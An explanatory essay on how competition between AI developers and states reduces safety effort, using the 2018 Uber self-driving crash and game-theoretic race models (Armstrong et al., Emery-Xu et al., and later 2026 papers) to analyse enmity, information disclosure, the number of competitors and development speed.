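# How competition between AI developers and states changes decisions about safety

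## What competitive pressure is and why good intentions may not be enough

Competition between AI developers, and between the states where they work, affects how carefully they build and release AI systems. A company or government may sincerely want AI to be safe and still choose less safety than it would like, because it fears that a rival will get ahead while it tests and waits. The problem mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Competition can reduce their safety effort, which is the time, computing power, money and restraint they devote to lowering the chance of harm.

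### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the crash to argue that incentives, as well as bad engineering, cause accidents. By their account, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

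When that essay appeared, the official account was still preliminary. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted its blander reason for the missing brake: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the final account nine months after the essay. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), complicates the story.

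The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier positions at each switch, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software did not detect the coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. It was designed to hold back emergency braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real and to let the human operator take over. It was also designed not to brake hard just to lessen the impact if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the car hit Herzberg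 at 39 miles per hour.

The sensors detected her in time, but the software did not correctly identify her. The car, a Volvo, also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The core of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account still holds if we read it as being about Volvo's braking system.

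Their account of the motive is less well supported, because the reasons the NTSB recorded are technical. Uber told investigators that it suppressed its software's braking because false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Volvo's automatic braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake module could not rank conflicting commands.

The evidence about Uber's rivals and chief executive comes from journalism. A year before the crash, Morris (2017) described Uber as years behind the competition on a technology the company called an "existential" necessity. In the week after the crash, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' cars for more than a year while the company cut back some precautions. The fullest account is a November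 2018 investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017 the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They wrote that this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre is itself dangerous if the drivers behind are not paying attention. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a shorter piece by Matousek and Bort for the same outlet, cautiously describes the wish to impress the chief executive as a motive "in part".

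The order of the two emails is suggestive but proves little, and what happened after the crash is better evidence. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. The technical obstacles were real, but nine months of work removed them, and nobody had made that work a priority before the crash. The clearest trade of safety for speed in the NTSB's findings was Uber's decision in the autumn of 2017 to go from two operators per car to one. Uber told the investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

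### The structural view of risk

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most people divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that somebody uses a system unethically, typically with malice. An accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the end of the causal chain, where a person misused the technology or an engineer might have been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which also considers what led up to that point. Structural risk comes from incentives and circumstances, and would arise even among competent people who mean well.

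Their test is to ask whether the danger would have gone away if one person or firm had behaved differently. If it would have stayed much the same, because somebody else in the same position would have done the same thing, then the cause lies in the position. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which skier set it off.

Technology and incentives influence each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate how technology changes incentives with the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables required states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, the network helped turn a crisis into a general war even though every train ran as intended. AI might do something similar if it let one state track another's missile submarines. The threatened state would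 then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Incentives also change technology by affecting which risks its makers take, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe place the Uber crash in this category.

Whether the crash passes their own test depends on who counts as the one actor. If it is the engineers who wrote the email, the crash passes, because their successors would have faced the same demonstration and the same worry about their jobs. If it is the company, the crash does not pass, because changing the company's conduct sharply reduces the danger from its cars, as Uber showed when it restored the Volvo brake and the second operator. Its competitors' cars had also been failing less often. The case is good evidence of structural pressure inside a firm, but rather poor evidence that a market forces every firm in it to be reckless.

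### How hard a contest presses

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as the amount by which an actor's chance of winning rises when it puts in a little more effort and its rivals' effort stays the same. On a graph with effort along the bottom and the chance of winning up the side, this pressure is the slope of the curve.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of racing AI companies, assumes that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by a fixed factor, *e*^κ, where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. With two rivals, a company's chance of winning, *p*, then rises with its head start at a rate of κ*p*(1 − *p*) per month. This rate is zero when κ is zero and, for a given κ, largest when *p* is one half.

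Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies are competing and each month of head start doubles a company's odds of winning. If a company is already five months ahead, gaining another month by skipping tests raises its chance of winning from 97 to 98.5 percent. If the companies are level, gaining a month raises its chance from 50 to 67 percent, an increase of almost 17 points rather than 1.5. In a lottery, where speed has no effect and κ is zero, the extra month leaves its chance at 50 percent.

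By this measure Uber, which was years behind its rivals, should have felt fairly little pressure from them. But the managers of its self-driving unit were also fighting to keep their project alive, and one smooth ride with the chief executive might have decided whether it survived. Outside competition had made this internal contest necessary, but the managers' incentives came from the internal contest itself.

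### What the contest leaves out

A good deal of safety also helps a company win. Customers don't want a car that keeps stopping for shadows or a chatbot that ignores its instructions, so competition will often supply safety of this kind. Other safety measures are neglected because they do nothing for an actor's chance of winning. Examples include having a second operator sit in the car for ten thousand uneventful hours, or spending a month looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour that no customer would have noticed. When Dafoe argues that competition erodes safety, he means this neglected kind, so his argument is consistent with car makers advertising their crash ratings.

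A separate reason actors take too little care over safety is the hazard externality, which is the share of the danger from an actor's speed that falls on others and that the actor doesn't take into account. If a rushed release carries an expected loss of 100 and the company and its shareholders would bear 5 of it, a purely self-interested board considers only those 5, and the other 95 are the externality.

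The externality is not the whole problem, because in a race even people who endanger only themselves may take unwise risks. Suppose the two companies are evenly matched and the winner gains a prize worth 100. Skipping a safety test saves a company a month but adds 10 in expected accident losses, all of which it bears itself. If neither skips, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50. If one company skips alone, its chance rises to 67 percent, and it expects about 57 after accident losses. If its rival has already skipped, skipping too restores its chance from 33 percent to 50, which again adds 17 in expected winnings against 10 in expected losses. Each company therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. When both skip, neither gains any ground, and each expects 40 instead of 50.

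The loss arises because anything that raises one company's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and neither considers the harm to its rival. Economists see the same pattern in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays its bid but only one gets the object. The calculation assumes that speed only moves a fixed prize from one company to the other. If customers benefit from getting the product a month sooner, that benefit offsets part of the loss.

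The contest and the externality therefore need separate treatment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has a version for each. In the first, the contest disappears. In the second, each company counts all the hazard its own research adds but still has to race. In the small example, a law that made each company pay for all the harm it did to outsiders would stop the companies from skipping tests only if it raised the cost of a skipped test above 17.

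### Who feels the pressure, and where it enters a decision

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a frontier developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI systems' capabilities and making those systems safer. The starting split of 45, 50 and 5 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of any real company. To give safety more computing power, the company has to give up either services to customers or progress on capabilities. Investors care about both, because they pay for the computers expecting a return and can put their next billion into a rival.

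A government can use regulation and liability to change the incentives of every company within its borders at once, provided that its regulators have the staff and the competence. But it also competes with other governments, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no higher authority regulates states the way governments regulate firms. They quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed.

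Dafoe later worked at Google DeepMind, one of the competing developers, as director of frontier safety and governance. While he held that position, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him about how a group that adopts an advantageous technology puts pressure on others to adopt it too or lose their resources. Such pressure can wear down safety, among other things, in a process called value erosion.

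Outside pressure affects a decision, such as whether to switch off a brake, through what one may call the choice architecture: the options available, the default if nobody objects, the deadline, and who has to prove what. The term comes from research on how the presentation of options steers consumers, for instance towards the default pension plan, but it fits organisations fairly well. At Uber, the demonstration set a deadline, and the "bad experience" count measured success in a way that registered needless stops but not a missing brake. Employees told Business Insider that some bonuses depended on hitting milestones quickly. The NTSB found that the unit had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads, so objecting was left to whoever felt bold enough. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department and let any employee request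 a halt to testing, changes that could matter even if nobody's intentions improved.

### Is "structural" too vague?

Even some people who find the concept of structural risk useful have criticized it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, warns against treating structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. Incentives contribute to almost any harm, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural. The co-author later went further in a reply to a reader, calling the vocabulary mostly an unnecessary abstraction. Harm usually comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and nobody can say how large a part incentives must play before the label applies. The same discussion produced an alternative scheme, borrowed from law, that grades harms by what the actor knew, from intent through recklessness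 and negligence to pure accident.

This seems right as an objection to a category, and the Uber crash supports it. An operator was watching her phone, engineers had built software that could not track a jaywalker, and managers wanted a smooth ride. Any one label would leave out two of these causes. The legal scale is probably better for deciding whom to blame, but it helps less in deciding what to change, because an engineer correctly found reckless can be replaced by another who faces the same deadline.

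The structural view is meant to address that second question, and the NTSB's recommendations show the difference. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and recorded no motive related to rivals. But it also listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors, and it asked federal regulators to require every company testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which until then had been voluntary.

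## How the prize for being first lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a structural explanation of AI risk, showing how competent people who mean well can end up in danger. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, issued it as a technical report, but later work usually cites the 2016 journal version. It uses a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Every team would rather avoid a disaster, and each takes exactly the precautions that serve its own aims.

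### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's system runs.

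Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a team that is 0.2 ahead in capability can keep its disaster risk 20 percentage points below its rival's and still tie.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity" (it is unrelated to the constant *e* in the earlier formula for a head start). A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster when *e* is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, explains that a team with an *e* of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

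Enmity (*e*) measures the prize for winning, which is the difference between winning and losing as a fraction of the difference between winning and disaster. Despite the name, it doesn't require hatred. A company that would lose its whole market to the winner has a high *e* even if its managers like the winner's managers.

### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. By going just under that level it wins the race and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the second team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

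*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can keep its lead at any safety level up to *D*/*e* and has no reason to go lower, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with Δ for the gap.

If the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the second team can overtake with a safety just under 0.3. It would do so, because it prefers a nearly 30 percent chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the second team could overtake only with a safety below zero, which is impossible. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

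With an enmity of 0.4 and the same gap, the leader can set its safety at 0.5. The second team could overtake by setting its safety just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The second team cuts its safety until its score matches the leader's, so the leader would lose if it added any precautions. The leader would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, so the 80 percent risk doesn't change who wins.

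### More teams

To calculate an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is then µ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as teams are added. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 0.5, their formula gives an 83 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 92 percent for five.

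The maximum capability, µ, also shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. That point will seldom decide the race if capabilities range up to 10, but it nearly always will if they range only up to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little speed.

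More than one model finds that risk rises with the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models labs that choose their speed directly, also finds that total risk rises with the number of labs in every case it calculates.

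Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the study, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because each then has room to pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market of two or three firms.

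### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The results so far assume that the teams know everything about each other. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought the last case was close to reality, because research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it.

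Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. A team without information has to pick one safety level for every situation, so it weighs a small gain in its chance of winning from lowering safety against the extra danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

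This calculation changes once a team knows its own capability. Lower safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. Doing so brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, which then have to cut safety too to guard against losing to it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, teams that don't know their own capability all choose a safety of 0.5, while teams that do know it choose a safety equal to half their capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 therefore chooses 0.2, and even the strongest possible team chooses no more than 0.5.

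When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader with a rival just behind must cut almost all its safety precautions, while one far ahead can keep more of them. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if all the teams happen to be weak. That becomes very unlikely as capability matters more (a higher µ), while the chance of a close race between the top two falls much more slowly. Public knowledge is therefore worse when µ is high, and can be better when both µ and enmity are low.

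The one exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk occurs when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all have low capability.

This applies only to information about how capable a rival is. It is not a reason to withhold information about how to make a system safe or about dangers found in testing.

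### When luck can decide the race

In the original model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that rule in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states competing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but luck also affects the result. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much luck matters.

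Decisiveness, like κ in the earlier formula for a head start, sets how strongly a lead improves the odds. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65 percent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins 95 percent. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety becomes *D*/*e*, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

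Risk generally rises with decisiveness, *m*. If the race is a coin toss, a state gains nothing by cutting safety, so both states choose complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises steadily with *m* when states know neither side's capability and when each knows only its own, unless the risk is zero to begin with. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than a coin toss. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply, then dips a little once *m* passes about 20.

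They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a weapon. Spending on the project soared. The United States went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which the team's calculations showed was improbable. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity is an obvious alternative explanation.

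### When disclosure helps and when it harms

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states that know nothing about capabilities are never in more danger than states that know their own. But whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is safer now depends on decisiveness. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below.

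If disclosure reveals a wide gap between two states, the laggard sees that cutting corners is futile, and both can be careful. If it reveals a narrow gap, both cut corners heavily. Luck weakens the second effect more than the first, because evenly matched states that know chance will largely decide between them gain little by cutting corners and quickly restore their precautions. A weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is responds more slowly, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

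Disclosing capabilities may do only modest harm, even in a very decisive race. With the values from that simulation, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are suggestive at best. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was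 ahead. The case also shows only how many weapons a state built, not how carefully it built them.

Albert Einstein regretted helping to start the atomic bomb project. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. He had acted because he feared a rival whose progress he couldn't see, and accurate information might have stopped him.

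Emery-Xu and colleagues give Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as an example of harmful disclosure. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. The launch revealed that the race was close and clearly sped it up. The United States failed to launch a satellite in December, then succeeded four months after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

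The lesson for AI depends on decisiveness (*m*), which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in a new field, where success requires searching through many ideas, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. A state's belief about *m* matters as much as its true value, so exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could lead a state to cut safety. AI companies fall between the public and private cases, because rivals can examine released systems but often not those a company still holds internally. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain in a continuing race.

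### One finish line and one choice

Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in real projects a loser's tests can also go wrong during development. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two sides' precautions. The larger the loser's weight, the more dangerous the race becomes. Part of a state's caution now makes its rival's victory safer, which the state values less than making its own victory safer, so it takes fewer precautions. If both sides count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner counted, unless they would have chosen complete safety in the original model. When the loser's weight is large and decisiveness is high, a race can become extremely dangerous even at fairly low enmity.

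The models also let each side choose its level of safety only once. If rivals can watch each other and adjust, one side's restraint can lead the other to show restraint too, which can't happen in the original model. Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others, but they don't model the steps.

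*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies how firms decide when to release an AI system. An advantage from being first can lead firms to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But competition can also make firms cautious. They may release later than would be best for them jointly, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experience.

A wide lead is also less reassuring in a race that unfolds over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which supports the original result that close races are the dangerous ones. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford and colleagues' work a larger gap lowers risk only when enmity is low, and raises it when enmity is high. The original result is therefore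 most reliable for rivals who could tolerate losing.

### Safety that also brings speed

A reader of *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The objection is sound, because in the model even safety that customers reward slows a team down.

The model can allow for this if any team can reach some level of safety without slowing down. Suppose that level is 0.3 in the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1. The second team now gains no speed by going below 0.3, so the leader can choose 0.5 and still be sure of winning. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent. Safety that doesn't slow teams down helps by more than its direct effect on the leader, because it also limits what the second team can gain by being reckless.

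Competition still reduces the precautions that don't also improve the product, which are the neglected safety described earlier. So the argument still holds, but for a smaller share of the precautions. How much smaller depends on how much of the work of preventing disasters also improves the product, and the model can't be used to determine that.

### A disaster that strikes everyone

Bova and colleagues point out that the original model gives every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster, which implies that disaster hurts them all equally. Zero is only the bottom of the model's scale, so the important comparison is between a firm's payoff in a disaster and its payoff from losing.

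Suppose that winning is worth 100 to each of two companies, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −400. Winning is then 100 better than losing and 500 better than disaster, so enmity, *e*, is 100/500, or 0.2. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety. Now suppose the companies care about only a twentieth of the damage because the rest falls on other people (the hazard externality). A disaster is then worth −20 to each of them. With the same prize and gap, enmity rises to 100/120, or 0.83, and the leader's safety drops to 0.24.

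Rivals can also differ in how much they worry about a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies worry more than autocracies do, and find that expected safety never falls, and may rise, as the rivals' average concern increases. But a more concerned state still lowers its safety when it faces a less careful rival, so its concern only partly protects it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, makes the cost of catastrophe a separate variable, which can exceed the value of winning. In the original model, this would only lower *e*. But the preprint also replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing at an assumed 15 percent risk. Near parity is still the most dangerous position, and both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough. When their fear is moderate, new outcomes are possible: both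 states may prefer a joint pause yet race because neither trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The second outcome can't happen in the original model, because the leader there always defends its lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another preprint, argues that even an enormous danger deters nobody from deploying. Its reasoning is that a catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy. This conflicts with the example above, in which a worse disaster made the leader more careful.

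The disagreement depends on whether one actor's choice changes the chance of disaster. An actor can ignore the harm from a disaster when choosing between waiting and deploying only if it expects to suffer that harm equally either way. This may be true of a company that is sure a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's own precautions determine the risk, so the size of the disaster still matters to the decision.

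Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago article that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

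## How competition sets the speed of development

In the race models described so far, teams choose how careful to be, and that choice determines their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models companies that all put the same effort into safety and choose how fast to go. This makes it possible to calculate how much faster they develop AI when they compete than when they decide together.

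### A race with a shared danger

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies go through it, each with its own AI system and computers, and each company's computing power doubles every six months. Each company always uses 5 percent of that power for safety research. It chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

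A company adds to the danger with every month it runs a powerful system and every step towards a stronger one whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three companies have at stake.

If there is no catastrophe, each company ends up with a valuable business, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as each of those businesses. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning leadership against that rival by 2.5. A company that finishes a year before both of its two rivals therefore wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

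### Why a small delay takes a large cut in research

A company that gives a share *x* of its computing power to capability research finishes after *T*(*x*) months, where

*e*^(γ*T*(*x*)) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × (*e*^(γ*T*₀) − 1).

Here *x*₀ and *T*₀ describe full speed, which is a 50 percent share and 18 months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. The growth rate γ makes research twice as fast every 12 months as the company's stock of computers grows. With these values the formula becomes

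2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*).

If a company cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the right-hand side is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months, only about four months longer. This is partly because research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so halving the computing power slows research by just 29 percent. With a fixed stock of computers, the period would still stretch to 25.5 months, but the stock keeps growing, so a slower company does its later work with more computers.

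A long delay requires an enormous cut in the research share. If the three companies chose jointly, they would spread the takeoff period over 69 months. The formula gives a research share of about 0.06 percent for that length, which matches the share given in the paper. That is roughly one eight-hundredth of the full-speed share, so research would nearly halt.

The joint plan nearly halts development, but not completely, because by month 69 the stock of computers is about 2,900 times its original size. Even 0.06 percent of that is more than three times the research computing power a full-speed company starts with. The companies in effect wait five years while safety research continues. They reach the middle of the model's capability scale only in month 64, then cover the second half in under five months, compared with three months at full speed.

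### The value of a month

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the value of a month, which in the model is the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. Danger here is the cumulative hazard, *H*, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so the full-speed *H* of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. The value of a month is *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*), where *H*′ is the hazard that a little more research adds and τ is the number of months it saves.

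At a research share of 50 percent, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, so another month lowers *H* by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. The safety knowledge gained in that month lowers *H* by about 0.11, but the added exposure to dangerous systems raises it by about 0.03. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, another month would only add exposure, and they would have no reason to slow down.

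Suppose one of the three companies is considering a month's delay. Only a third of the total danger comes from its own system, so *H* falls by a third of the value of a month. The company loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because it gets its money later, and another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so the full value must be at least about 8.3 percent.

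If all three companies delay together, *H* falls by the full value of a month and no company's odds of winning change. The delay is then worthwhile if its value exceeds 0.25 percent. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would require if they decided jointly.

In general, a racing company's threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the contest's sensitivity to speed, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, here one half. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent threshold, and the contest accounts for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, because a company ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The calculation doesn't include harm to the public.

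Removing the contest or the externality from the model gives the following results. The 37 months in the second row comes from applying the arrival formula to the paper's research share.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
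| Speed doesn't affect who wins, but the externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 5.8 percent depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, and the prize is the largest of those gains.

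More safety research lowers the risk, but a faster race cancels part of the benefit. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, racing companies would put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4.1 percent. By this reasoning, the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it lets each company choose its own speed.

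### More companies, full openness and restraint by one

In the model, when there are two companies, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four companies, each puts in 95 percent, the highest share the model allows, the takeoff period falls to 14.6 months, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Adding a company gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also means that each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

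The second effect comes from assuming that a given pace of research creates the same total danger no matter how many companies are doing it. If each new company instead adds as much danger as it would on its own, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rises.

Full openness has the opposite effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would too, because each company's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and increase everyone's danger in the same proportion. The companies would then choose the same near-halt as they would under a common rule.

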